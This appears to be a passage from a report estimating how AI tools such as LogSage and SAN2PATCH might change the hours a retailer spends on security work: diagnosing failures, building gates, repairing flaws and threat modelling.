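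One of the two deployment studies is an exception. It describes LogSage, a tool that ByteDance used on about 1.07 million pipeline runs to find out why builds and deployments had failed. When the tool named a cause, it was right more than 98% of the time. Faster diagnosis would help whenever a gate fails, but it doesn't show whether the application is secure. Among the coding studies, the repair tool SAN2PATCH produced successful patches 79.5% of the time in its own evaluation, so a developer would still have to find out which patches were bad.

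The mapping gives no figures for money or working hours saved. Chitraju and Pritom want future evaluations to measure computing cost and delay as well as effectiveness.

If AI tools halved the time each task takes, the retailer would save the most time on ordinary programming. Building gates and making repairs would take 140 fewer hours out of the first year's 500, compared with 60 fewer for writing attacks and checking drafts and 20 fewer for threat modelling. These figures optimistically assume that checking the tools' work takes no extra time.

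AI tools may also find more flaws to repair. Chertoff Group expects reports of critical flaws to surge as these tools uncover old ones. If the tools halved the time for each repair but found three times as many flaws, the retailer's repair work would grow from 120 hours to 180. The assistant would probably be safer, but the head of customer service might not get a smaller bill.
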